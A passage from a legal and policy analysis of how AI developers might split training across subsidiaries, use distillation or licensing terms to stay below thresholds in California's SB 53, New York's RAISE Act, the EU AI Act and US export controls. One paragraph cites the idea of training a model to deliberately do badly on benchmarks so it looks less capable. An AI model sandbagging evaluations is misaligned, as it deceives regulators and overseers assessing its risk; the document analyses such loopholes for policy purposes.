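| Case B: ParentCo | Outside the law, unless it used TuneCo's computation | Outside the law, unless it used TuneCo's computation | Large frontier developer, jointly |
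| Case B: TuneCo | Outside the law | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer, jointly |

### Specialised and distilled models

TuneCo might escape even on the wider reading if it made the model more specialised. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. If TuneCo fine-tuned ParentCo's model purely for chemistry, it could argue that it had not designed the result for general output. The state would reply that the model keeps the general abilities it started with. But TuneCo only needs to show that the model fails one condition, and a model specialised in chemistry may be more dangerous than a general assistant.

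Distillation is an easier way to avoid both laws, because neither law's counting rule includes the teacher's computation. A student model that TuneCo trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would not be a frontier model under any of the readings above. California encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

### What TuneCo would escape and what ParentCo would still owe

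The table lists the main duties. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping to create certain weapons, by committing certain acts such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

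| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new or substantially modified model it releases | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report dangers (California only) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
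| Summarise risk assessments in the release report | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File an ownership statement and pay a fee (New York only) | No | Yes |

In case B, if both companies are outside the law, the group avoids the whole list for this model. In case A, only TuneCo avoids it. The most serious loss is probably the risk assessment for TuneCo's version. ParentCo has to assess its own model, but the public would be using a version that neither company had to assess.

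#### The release report

ParentCo must publish a release report when it deploys a model, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party. It could give the model to TuneCo and claim the exemption for transfers made mainly for development, much as it could have under the RAISE draft. ParentCo would then have deployed nothing, and TuneCo could release its version without a report because it would not be a frontier developer.

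That defence would fail if ParentCo sold the finished model through its own service. ParentCo would then be deploying a substantially modified version of a frontier model, and the duty to publish a report applies no matter who modified it.

#### The framework and the safety staff

ParentCo's framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. ParentCo has some freedom to write the framework so that it leaves out models that subsidiaries such as TuneCo modify, but the framework is public, so anyone can notice the omission. If the framework instead promises tests for every model built on ParentCo's weights, the state can penalise ParentCo for breaking that promise. The ban on misleading statements also covers statements about how ParentCo manages its models' risks, so ParentCo can't publicly claim to control those risks if it knows that TuneCo releases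 untested versions of the models.

California's AI whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. If the group moved these employees to TuneCo along with the fine-tuning, they would lose those protections and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

#### Transfers of the model

A company that has trained a frontier model remains its developer under both laws, so ParentCo can't shed its duties by selling the model to TuneCo. The RAISE Act's first draft would have allowed this. In New York, a large frontier developer must also renew its ownership statement whenever it transfers ownership of the model, which would alert the state to a sale within the group. Licensing the model to TuneCo might not trigger the renewal. The statement lists only those who own the developer, so ParentCo's statement would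 not have to mention TuneCo.

### Incidents involving a model that someone else modified

Developers have worried about being held responsible for too much. *More on SB 53* points out that an original developer may know nothing about a stranger's changes to its model, particularly if it has published the weights and the stranger is anonymous. It proposed a sentence stating that modifications by "unaffiliated third parties" create no new duty to publish a release report, but California did not add it.

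Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, made a similar distinction for developers that claim limited knowledge in an incident report. The amended New York law makes no such distinction between affiliated and unaffiliated modifiers.

The memo may still help the state because it assumed that the original developer would report incidents involving versions that others had modified. That supports treating TuneCo's version as one of ParentCo's models, at least for incident reports, though a sentence the legislature did not enact is weak authority. Without that sentence, ParentCo could tell the state that it knows little about TuneCo's changes. Nothing in the text prevents this, but ParentCo would have trouble saying so honestly if it had access to TuneCo's engineers.

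The reporting deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe so. California gives it 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If TuneCo's engineers find a problem and do not tell ParentCo, ParentCo could argue that its deadline has not started to run, because neither law treats an affiliate's knowledge as the developer's own. A court would probably be less receptive to that argument if the same managers ran both companies.

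### Penalties

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is only 0.05% of ParentCo's annual revenue, and $3 million is only 0.15%, but $1 million is a tenth of TuneCo's revenue.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 allowed larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California also cut its maximum fine from $10 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The current fines give a large developer little reason to set up a subsidiary, and it would be more likely to do so to avoid publishing risk assessments or reporting incidents.

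Combining affiliates' revenue has the most effect on these penalties, because both states reserve them for large frontier developers. A small independent start-up that trained a frontier model would have to publish the basic reports, but the attorney general could not fine it under these provisions for failing to do so. If TuneCo were a frontier developer, it could be fined, because ParentCo's revenue would make it a large one.

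New York can also charge $1,000 for each day a company operates without an ownership statement, or up to $365,000 a year. That provision applies to "any person" who develops or releases "a large frontier model", a term the law doesn't define. The state might try to use it against TuneCo, but only a large frontier developer has to file the statement.

The amended New York law still lets ParentCo blame TuneCo for harm, but it no longer extends that argument to violations of the Act.

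### Criticism of the revenue threshold

The Assembly committee reports that SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. The main criticism is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. *More on SB 53* argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trains it. The threshold also counts all of a company's revenue, even from business unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, and any of them would become a large frontier developer by training one frontier model.

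The critic also argues that such thresholds can favour large buyers that outsource regulated work to small, exempt suppliers. Combining affiliates' revenue prevents this if the buyer controls the supplier, but may not if the supplier is an independent company working under a long contract, because neither law defines control.

The threshold also misses companies with a lot of money but little revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to do large training runs without generating revenue. New York's original test, which counted spending on computation, would have covered such a company. The threshold is also based on the preceding year's revenue, so it applies to fast-growing developers only after a delay.

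The argument for the threshold is that compliance is expensive, and exempting small firms may keep the law from protecting established companies against new competitors. The critic accepts this as a practical argument. California's legislature seems to have seen the exemption as provisional, since it wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

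At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, which would change New York's law. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover frontier model developers that have spent more than $1 billion on those models over three years, partly to reach well-funded companies without public products. It would also require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the existing maximum fines would apply per day, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million.

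The three-year period would make it harder for a group to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending. A group that split $1.8 billion a year equally among three companies would avoid Ball and Ramakrishnan's one-year test, but each company would spend $1.8 billion over three years and exceed New York's proposed threshold. The group would need at least six companies to keep each one below it.

A spending test would not by itself solve the problem in case B. ParentCo already has more than enough revenue to count as large, but it falls outside the law because it did not use 10^26 operations on its own.

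### Who can revise the definitions

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly committee notes that later amendments removed this power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and recommend updates to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

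The department could therefore recommend counting affiliates' computation together. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A group-wide count would be fairly predictable for companies, since ParentCo can plan for both companies, but harder for outsiders to verify. The Legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt any recommendation.

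New York gave its regulator more power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), can adopt rules to implement the law "as needed" and consider additional reporting and publication requirements. In case A, it could try to require ParentCo to report on models its subsidiaries fine-tune. ParentCo is already a large frontier developer, so such a rule would add to its duties without changing whom the law covers.

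In case B, the office would first have to establish that the law covers someone. A rule explaining when related companies act in concert would have some support in the statute, support that the Federal Reserve lacked when it tried to redefine a bank. A rule that added up affiliates' computation in every case would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the legislature mentioned affiliates in the revenue test but not in the computation test. From January 2028, the office must also publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

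### Guidance and federal challenges up to December 2026

New York has spent the autumn preparing to apply its law. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT had made its first full-time hire by September. The state has since opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. If TuneCo considers itself outside the law, it will not register, and DIGIT would have to find it another way.

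The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17. National Law Review describes filing guidance that includes a deadline of 30 days after each quarter for summaries of internal risks. It suggests that each company write a memorandum recording its assumptions about computation and its affiliates' revenue. TuneCo's memorandum would show which operations the company had counted, and could become evidence if the state later disagreed.

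Federal law could still displace both statutes. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order directed federal agencies to challenge laws that depart from a "minimally burdensome national standard". In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, including, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, laws on AI development.

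The order did not itself suspend either state's law, and Cooley explains that both remain in force unless Congress or a court acts. In late November, New York was still preparing for its law to take effect in January. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. If Congress barred states from regulating AI development and set no duties of its own, ParentCo could do its own fine-tuning without having to report to either state, and would not need TuneCo.

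## The EU AI Act and the company that modifies a model

California and New York both use a developer's revenue to decide how extensive its duties are. The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for developers of general-purpose models, and its main computation threshold, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower than theirs. ParentCo's own training exceeds that threshold in both case A and case B, so dividing the training does not take the group outside the Act. It is uncertain whether anyone has duties for the version that TuneCo releases.

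### Duties by role

The Act gives different duties to the companies that develop, import, distribute and use AI, and gives providers the most. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition, under which a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A provider can be small and can be based anywhere.

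The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

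The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

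### The one-third rule

Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider under the Commission's guidelines only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modification took more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

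The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents one third as more of a fixed threshold. The difference could matter to TuneCo, because a small training run that produced a dangerous new ability might meet the general test without reaching one third.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at one third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. In case A, TuneCo's 6 × 10^24 operations are only 3% of ParentCo's but nearly twice this cutoff. An outside company that did the same work without knowing ParentCo's total would probably become a provider, while TuneCo can ask its parent for the number and stay exempt.

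The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more computation for a larger model. It expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. This assumption about foreseeability fits unrelated companies better than subsidiaries, because ParentCo can find out exactly what TuneCo plans to do.

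One third also looks high as a threshold for changed capability, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics with a smaller share, even on the higher estimate. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must generally appoint a representative there. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines do not explicitly limit those duties to the modification.

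### Work done on the original provider's behalf

The one-third rule applies only to a company that is "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf". Under the guidelines, anything the original provider does to a model after the main pre-training run, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same model's life cycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that such work therefore never creates a new model, however much computation it takes.

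If TuneCo fine-tunes the model on ParentCo's behalf, ParentCo has to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date to cover the fine-tuned model. This addresses the subsidiary problem better than anything in the California or New York laws, because the Commission would not have to show that TuneCo reached a threshold or that ParentCo meant to avoid one.

The guidelines do not define "on behalf of" and contain no rule on subsidiaries or affiliates. A footnote calls for case-by-case assessment and suggests that control of the model's weights may be an important factor. If TuneCo sent training data to ParentCo's servers and never held the weights, ParentCo would probably count as the modifier. If ParentCo gave TuneCo a copy of the weights, TuneCo would have a better claim to be acting for itself.

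The contract between ParentCo and TuneCo would matter too. If ParentCo paid TuneCo to fine-tune the model to its specifications, TuneCo would clearly be working on ParentCo's behalf. A licence that let TuneCo choose its own products and keep the revenue would suggest that TuneCo was working for itself. But a parent that wholly owns a subsidiary can choose whichever contract it prefers, so the Commission would need to look at who actually makes the decisions.

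#### Whether ParentCo "has a model developed"

The Act could also cover ParentCo through its definition of a provider, which includes a company that has someone else develop a model. In the guidelines' example, actor A is the provider because actor B develops the model on A's behalf and A places it on the market.

ParentCo would match the first half of that example if it commissioned TuneCo's work. But the definition also requires ParentCo to place the model on the market under its own name or trademark, which it has not done if TuneCo sells the model under TuneCo's brand. The phrase therefore works poorly against a developer whose subsidiary deals with the public, although it works well against one that hides behind a contractor and sells the result itself. The Commission would do better to rely on the life-cycle rule, which has no branding condition.

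#### A licence that excludes the EU

The guidelines also let an original developer avoid the provider role by barring its model from the EU. Suppose ParentCo supplies its model to TuneCo outside the EU, and TuneCo builds it into a chatbot that it launches in the EU. ParentCo is normally the provider of the model. But if ParentCo has excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", TuneCo becomes the provider.

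This rule protects a developer whose customer ignores the licence terms. Within a group, it could let ParentCo choose which company owes the duties. ParentCo could forbid EU use in its licence, let TuneCo launch in the EU anyway and collect the profits. The Commission could argue that a parent has not clearly excluded a use it allows its own subsidiary, but the guidelines do not address this.

#### Older models

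ParentCo might want the Commission to treat TuneCo's version as ParentCo's own if the base model was on the EU market before August 2, 2025. Providers of such models have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this extension to a model's whole life cycle. A version that TuneCo fine-tuned on ParentCo's behalf in 2026 would therefore share the later deadline. An independent company that modified the same model heavily enough to become a provider would get no extension for its new model.

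### Cases A and B, and two sister companies

The outcome depends much more on whether TuneCo acts for ParentCo than on how much computation it uses:

| | TuneCo acts on ParentCo's behalf | TuneCo acts for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Case A (3% of the original) | ParentCo is responsible for the final version | TuneCo is probably not a provider |
| Case B (22% of the original) | ParentCo is responsible for the final version | TuneCo is probably not a provider |
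| TuneCo and a sister company add 30% each | ParentCo is responsible for the final version | Neither exceeds one third |
| Case B at one tenth of the scale | ParentCo's model is presumed to pose systemic risk | Neither company has systemic-risk duties |

Even if TuneCo acts for itself in cases A and B, ParentCo still has duties for the original model once it is on the EU market. The Commission's reason for the one-third rule implies that an original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. ParentCo's risk assessment should therefore consider what fine-tuning could do to its model, though this is less thorough than testing the version TuneCo releases.

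The one-third rule has a gap when sister companies modify a model in turn. Suppose ParentCo's model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, as in case A. TuneCo adds 6 × 10^25 and passes the model to a sister company, which adds another 6 × 10^25. Together they have added 60% of the original computation, but each has added only 30%. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications, whether or not the companies are related. The proposal for a 15% cut-off, by contrast, included the words "in the aggregate".

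The guidelines also leave the second company's baseline unclear. If the "original model" is the one this sister company received from TuneCo, the sister company's allowance compounds, as it could under the 15% proposal, and rises to 8.7 × 10^25 operations. The Commission could reply that the one-third threshold is only indicative and that the two companies together changed the model significantly, but it would still have to decide which of them was the provider.

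The last row of the table is the EU's version of case B. If ParentCo used 9 × 10^24 operations and TuneCo used 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. If TuneCo acted on ParentCo's behalf, ParentCo would have to count TuneCo's work, and the model would pass the systemic-risk threshold. Otherwise, ParentCo's model would stay below the threshold, and TuneCo would not become a provider, because it used only 22% as much compute as ParentCo. Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact.

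#### Distilled models

Under the guidelines, a student model trained by distillation with more than 10^23 operations is normally a general-purpose model in its own right, so TuneCo would be its provider and owe the basic duties. If TuneCo instead fine-tuned ParentCo's model with the same 6 × 10^24 operations, it would probably owe no duties.

Distillation would benefit the group mainly by letting it avoid the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines leave the teacher's training out of the student's total, so a student trained with 6 × 10^24 operations stays below the 10^25 threshold. They count the computation used to generate private training data, including examples the developer discards, but not the computation used to generate publicly accessible data. ParentCo could therefore reduce the student's total by publishing the teacher's outputs.

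In case B, the student's 2 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold even without counting the teacher's. If TuneCo acted on ParentCo's behalf, the Commission could argue in either case that the student was part of ParentCo's model. The guidelines adopt a broad meaning of "model" because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where a model begins and ends.

### Other ways around the Act

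Yew and colleagues sort the possible ways around the Act into three tiers. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or move itself or its product into a category with lighter duties. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs, which gives companies a reason to try.

Some first-tier methods need no subsidiary. A company could run its AI abroad and have a person there use the output to make decisions about people in the EU, then argue that only the human decision reached the EU. In the third tier, a developer could make its model appear not to pose systemic risk by choosing benchmarks on which it looks less capable, or by training it to deliberately do badly on them.

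#### Shifting the operator's role

Yew and colleagues describe how the provider of an AI system (a finished product, such as a recruitment tool, not the model inside it) might pass that role to a customer. A customer that changes a system's intended purpose can become its provider if the new use is high-risk. This gives the original provider a reason to define the purpose narrowly and to avoid thinking about other likely uses. A customer that wants to avoid becoming the provider might adapt the system with written prompts instead of fine-tuning, so that it can deny having made a "substantial modification".

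Between unrelated companies, these incentives partly offset each other, because a customer has reason to refuse duties that the seller is trying to shed. ParentCo and TuneCo don't have opposing interests, so they can agree on whichever description of the product puts the duties on the company with less to lose.

#### The research exemption

The Act does not apply to models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The July 2026 amendments did not change either exemption.

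Yew and colleagues point out that the first exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could label its work as research while knowing that some of the resulting data or models would probably be used in products. They compare this to Japan's use of a scientific exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

The exemption is probably narrower than this suggests. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that it covers uses such as building models for safety experiments, and that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. Calling TuneCo a research company would no longer help ParentCo once TuneCo released its model to the public.

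Under the guidelines, a group that keeps the model for its own use can still count as placing it on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Kwon and Casper add that a model built into an internal system generally counts as placed on the market too.

In practice, a research subsidiary could hold a model that the Act covers without the Commission knowing. Kwon and Casper note that under the EU's code of practice for these models, developers submit detailed reports when they place a model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mostly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

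#### The proposed remedies

Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers clarify that adding a layer of human review or ordinary software does not take an AI system outside the Act. They propose using technical standards to add conditions to the exemptions and to settle how developers count operations when training is spread across many separate devices. They also suggest independent risk assessments to give companies less freedom to classify themselves.

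These remedies would make it harder to misuse the research exemption, and an independent assessor might question a contrived division of roles. But none of them would combine the work of affiliated companies, so an assessor could count TuneCo's operations accurately and still conclude that it had used less than a third of the original amount.

### Whether to regulate downstream developers directly

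The one-third rule leaves most of the responsibility with original developers. Williams and colleagues examine whether it should. They describe almost the same manoeuvre as the one in the worked example. If a law barred only original developers from training on certain data, one of them could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on that data.

They see this as one of the main weaknesses of regulating only original developers. The regulator may also be unable to act against a downstream developer that makes a model dangerous. Original developers might respond to the pressure by prohibiting modifications or monitoring their customers closely, which would strengthen their market position and threaten privacy. Many of their possible controls also do not work once they have published a model's weights.

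Direct duties on downstream developers would let the regulator act against whoever made the harmful change, and well-meaning developers would know what is expected of them. Even a simple registration requirement would help a regulator learn who is modifying models and how. The main objection is that the duties would apply to so many people. Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, some of which would leave the market or ignore the rules, and the regulator would need far more staff. Many downstream developers also lack the information or access they need to assess the risks they create.

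Williams and colleagues conclude that policymakers should first issue voluntary guidance and require original developers to plan for foreseeable modifications. They would add direct duties only if enough harm from modified models continued, and only for developers that meet these conditions:

- the original model is already subject to regulation
- the developer knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way, or has other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk

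Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much greater ability in a high-risk field, or heavy use of computing power. The company that modified the model would have to register and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

This proposal handles TuneCo better than the one-third rule. If TuneCo removed ParentCo's safeguards, it would owe the duties whether it had used 3% or 22% of the original computation. TuneCo would also find it hard to claim ignorance, since it can get test results and warnings from its parent. Under California's law, the first condition could exclude case B, because ParentCo's base model falls below the state's threshold. In the EU, both cases meet the condition.

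The large number of downstream developers is a good reason to regulate hobbyists and start-ups slowly, but it matters little for subsidiaries of large developers, which are few and can share their parent's compliance staff. Williams and colleagues do not propose a separate rule for subsidiaries, but a legislature could impose direct duties on these companies first, without waiting for evidence about other downstream developers.

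Their comparison with aviation also suggests what those duties might include. A company that modifies a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate, which covers the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. By contrast, the EU requires a company that modifies an AI model to document only what it changed.

### Enforcement and fines since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the July amendments also gave the office power to inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalty payments.

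The same amendments contain a rule written for corporate groups. The AI Office already supervised AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that its exclusive authority now extends, with some exceptions, to systems built on a model from the "same group of undertakings". (A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written after the political agreement but before the amendments took effect, gives the narrower wording "same undertaking".)

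If TuneCo builds a chatbot on ParentCo's model, the AI Office will therefore usually supervise both companies, which should make it easier to see how they divide the work. But the rule determines who supervises a system, not who is the provider of a model. ParentCo could even cite the rule to argue that EU lawmakers mention groups when they want to include them, and that the definition of a provider doesn't mention them.

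#### Whose turnover counts

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If TuneCo is the provider and only its own turnover of $10 million counts, 3% is $300,000, so the maximum is €15 million, which is more than TuneCo earns in a year. If the whole group's turnover counts, the maximum is about $60 million.

EU competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one "undertaking". In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed a presumption that a parent exercises decisive influence over a subsidiary it wholly owns. The Commission can then fine the parent for the subsidiary's conduct. In *ILVA* (2025), a data protection case, the court used the same concept of an undertaking to set the maximum fine.

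The Commission could ask the court to extend this reasoning to the AI Act. ParentCo would reply that the preamble to the data protection law expressly refers to the competition-law concept, while the AI Act bases these fines on the turnover of "providers". No known decision under the AI Act has settled the question. Even if the Commission won, group turnover would only increase the fine for a provider that broke the rules, and would not make TuneCo a provider.

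TuneCo would probably not benefit from the Act's concessions to small companies. The amendments adopt the EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, from a 2003 recommendation, which adds a controlling parent's staff and turnover to the company's own. The Act's definition cites only the recommendation's article on size limits, but the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to the definition in the whole annex.

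### The anti-circumvention clause in the Digital Markets Act

The EU already has a rule against dividing a business to stay below a threshold, in the Digital Markets Act of 2022. The Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest online platforms. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes thresholds including 45 million monthly users in the EU and either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion.

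Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent those thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means. The Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper. It can also demand information from a company it suspects of splitting its services, even if it has not yet designated that company.

A version for AI might forbid a company to divide the training or modification of a model in order to stay below a computation threshold. This would fit the two sister companies well, since the only apparent reason for passing the model from one to the other is to keep each below one third. It would fit an ordinary fine-tuning subsidiary less well, because developers normally train models in stages and often use contractors. The Commission would have to prove that a group had divided the work to avoid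 the threshold and not for a business reason, just as an American regulator relying on the *Papa* decision would have to prove purpose.

The clause also depends on the Digital Markets Act's definition of an "undertaking", the entity to which that law applies, as including companies linked by control. Adding Article 13 to the AI Act without that definition would let TuneCo and its sister company argue that neither was a provider and that the prohibition did not apply to them.

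If lawmakers also adopted the definition, they might hardly need the prohibition for wholly owned companies. ParentCo, TuneCo and the sister would be a single undertaking, so all their fine-tuning would be the original provider's own work, and the one-third rule would not apply. The prohibition would still be useful against a company that ParentCo financed but did not control, because it covers splitting the work by contract. The prohibition would do little about distillation unless lawmakers also changed the counting rule, because the teacher model's computation does not count even when a single company does everything.

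The Commission could make part of this change without new legislation, because the one-third rule appears only in its own guidelines. It could state that successive modifications by affiliated companies count together, and that it will presume a controlled company acts on its parent's behalf unless the group shows otherwise. A developer could challenge that reading in the Court of Justice, but the Act left the question open, so the Commission would not be changing a number set by the legislature.

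## Ownership tests in US export controls and in AI companies' terms of service

The EU's guidelines leave open whether a subsidiary acts for its parent. US export controls have dealt with a similar question for years, because they restrict what certain foreign companies can buy, and many of those companies have subsidiaries. In this section's example, the subsidiary therefore belongs to the customer rather than the developer. Suppose ParentCo is a foreign company under US restrictions, and its foreign subsidiary, TuneCo, wants American chips or access to an American model. Whether TuneCo can get them depends mostly on who owns it.

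### How listing a company left its subsidiaries free

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A seller needs a licence to supply these organisations with items that the export rules cover, and BIS generally refuses to grant one.

Until September 2025, BIS applied the list only to entities that were not "legally distinct" from a listed company (Federal Register, 2025). A listed company's branch in the same country was restricted too, even under another name, because it was legally the same company. A subsidiary was a separate company, so it could keep buying until BIS listed it as well. BIS worried that listed companies would keep creating new subsidiaries, and it frequently had to publish further rules to add them.

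According to Kharon, a firm that researches corporate ownership, BIS listed the Chinese chip designer Shanghai Biren and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries in October 2023. Two new subsidiaries appeared after that, both registered to design chips and one also to import and export technology. A year and a half later, neither faced any US restriction. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers of language models, set up a wholly owned subsidiary about five weeks after BIS listed it. The subsidiary had $63 million in paid-in capital, a licence to develop AI software and some of the same leaders as its parent.

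Kharon does not report that any of these subsidiaries bought American technology for its parent, and a growing company may have ordinary reasons to form new subsidiaries. Even under the old standard, TuneCo could not simply have bought chips and handed them to ParentCo. Kharon quotes BIS guidance that a sale probably breaks the rules if the buyer acts as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed company. But BIS can apply that guidance only if it finds out what TuneCo did with the chips. If TuneCo used them itself for work that benefited the whole group, BIS had little to object to under the old standard.

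Sellers have also sent goods through their own subsidiaries, with less success. In 2021 and 2022, the American company Applied Materials shipped chipmaking machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a listed Chinese customer, without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that Applied Materials and the subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. Shipping through the subsidiary did not remove the need for a licence, because the final recipient was on the list.

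### The 50% rule and its suspension

On September 29, 2025, BIS replaced the old standard with the Affiliates Rule, usually called the 50% rule. It extends the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies together own "50 percent or more", directly or indirectly. The same ownership test applies to companies owned by military end users on a separate list, or by people and companies under certain Treasury sanctions. If a company's owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to it.

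BIS took the test from the Treasury's sanctions office, which has used it for many years. To apply it, BIS does not have to prove why ParentCo created TuneCo. The *Papa* decision on American employers and the anti-circumvention clause in the EU's Digital Markets Act both depend on purpose, which is much harder to prove than a shareholding.

A seller can be liable even if it did not know who owned the customer. If it knows that a listed company holds some of the customer's shares but can't determine how many, it has to resolve the doubt, get a licence or use an exception that applies. A subsidiary can ask for an exclusion, which a government committee may grant if it sees no significant risk that goods will reach the listed owner.

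The rule was in effect for only six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, under a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. Days before the suspension was due to expire, BIS extended it through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the extension does not repeal the rule. BIS has yet to consider the public comments on the rule and has not said whether it will change the text.

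As of December 2026, BIS's 50% rule is suspended, so an unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is still free of the list's restrictions unless it acts as a front. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) advises exporters to prepare for the rule to return on January 10, though the date may depend on trade diplomacy. The suspension, which benefits Shanghai Biren's new subsidiaries, resulted from a bargain over minerals and is unrelated to whether the ownership test works.

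### Advanced chips and rented computing power

For the most advanced AI chips, BIS has used a different test since 2023. A seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The test applies wherever the buyer is located outside the United States. The parent does not have to be on any list, so the test covers a new subsidiary from the day it is formed.

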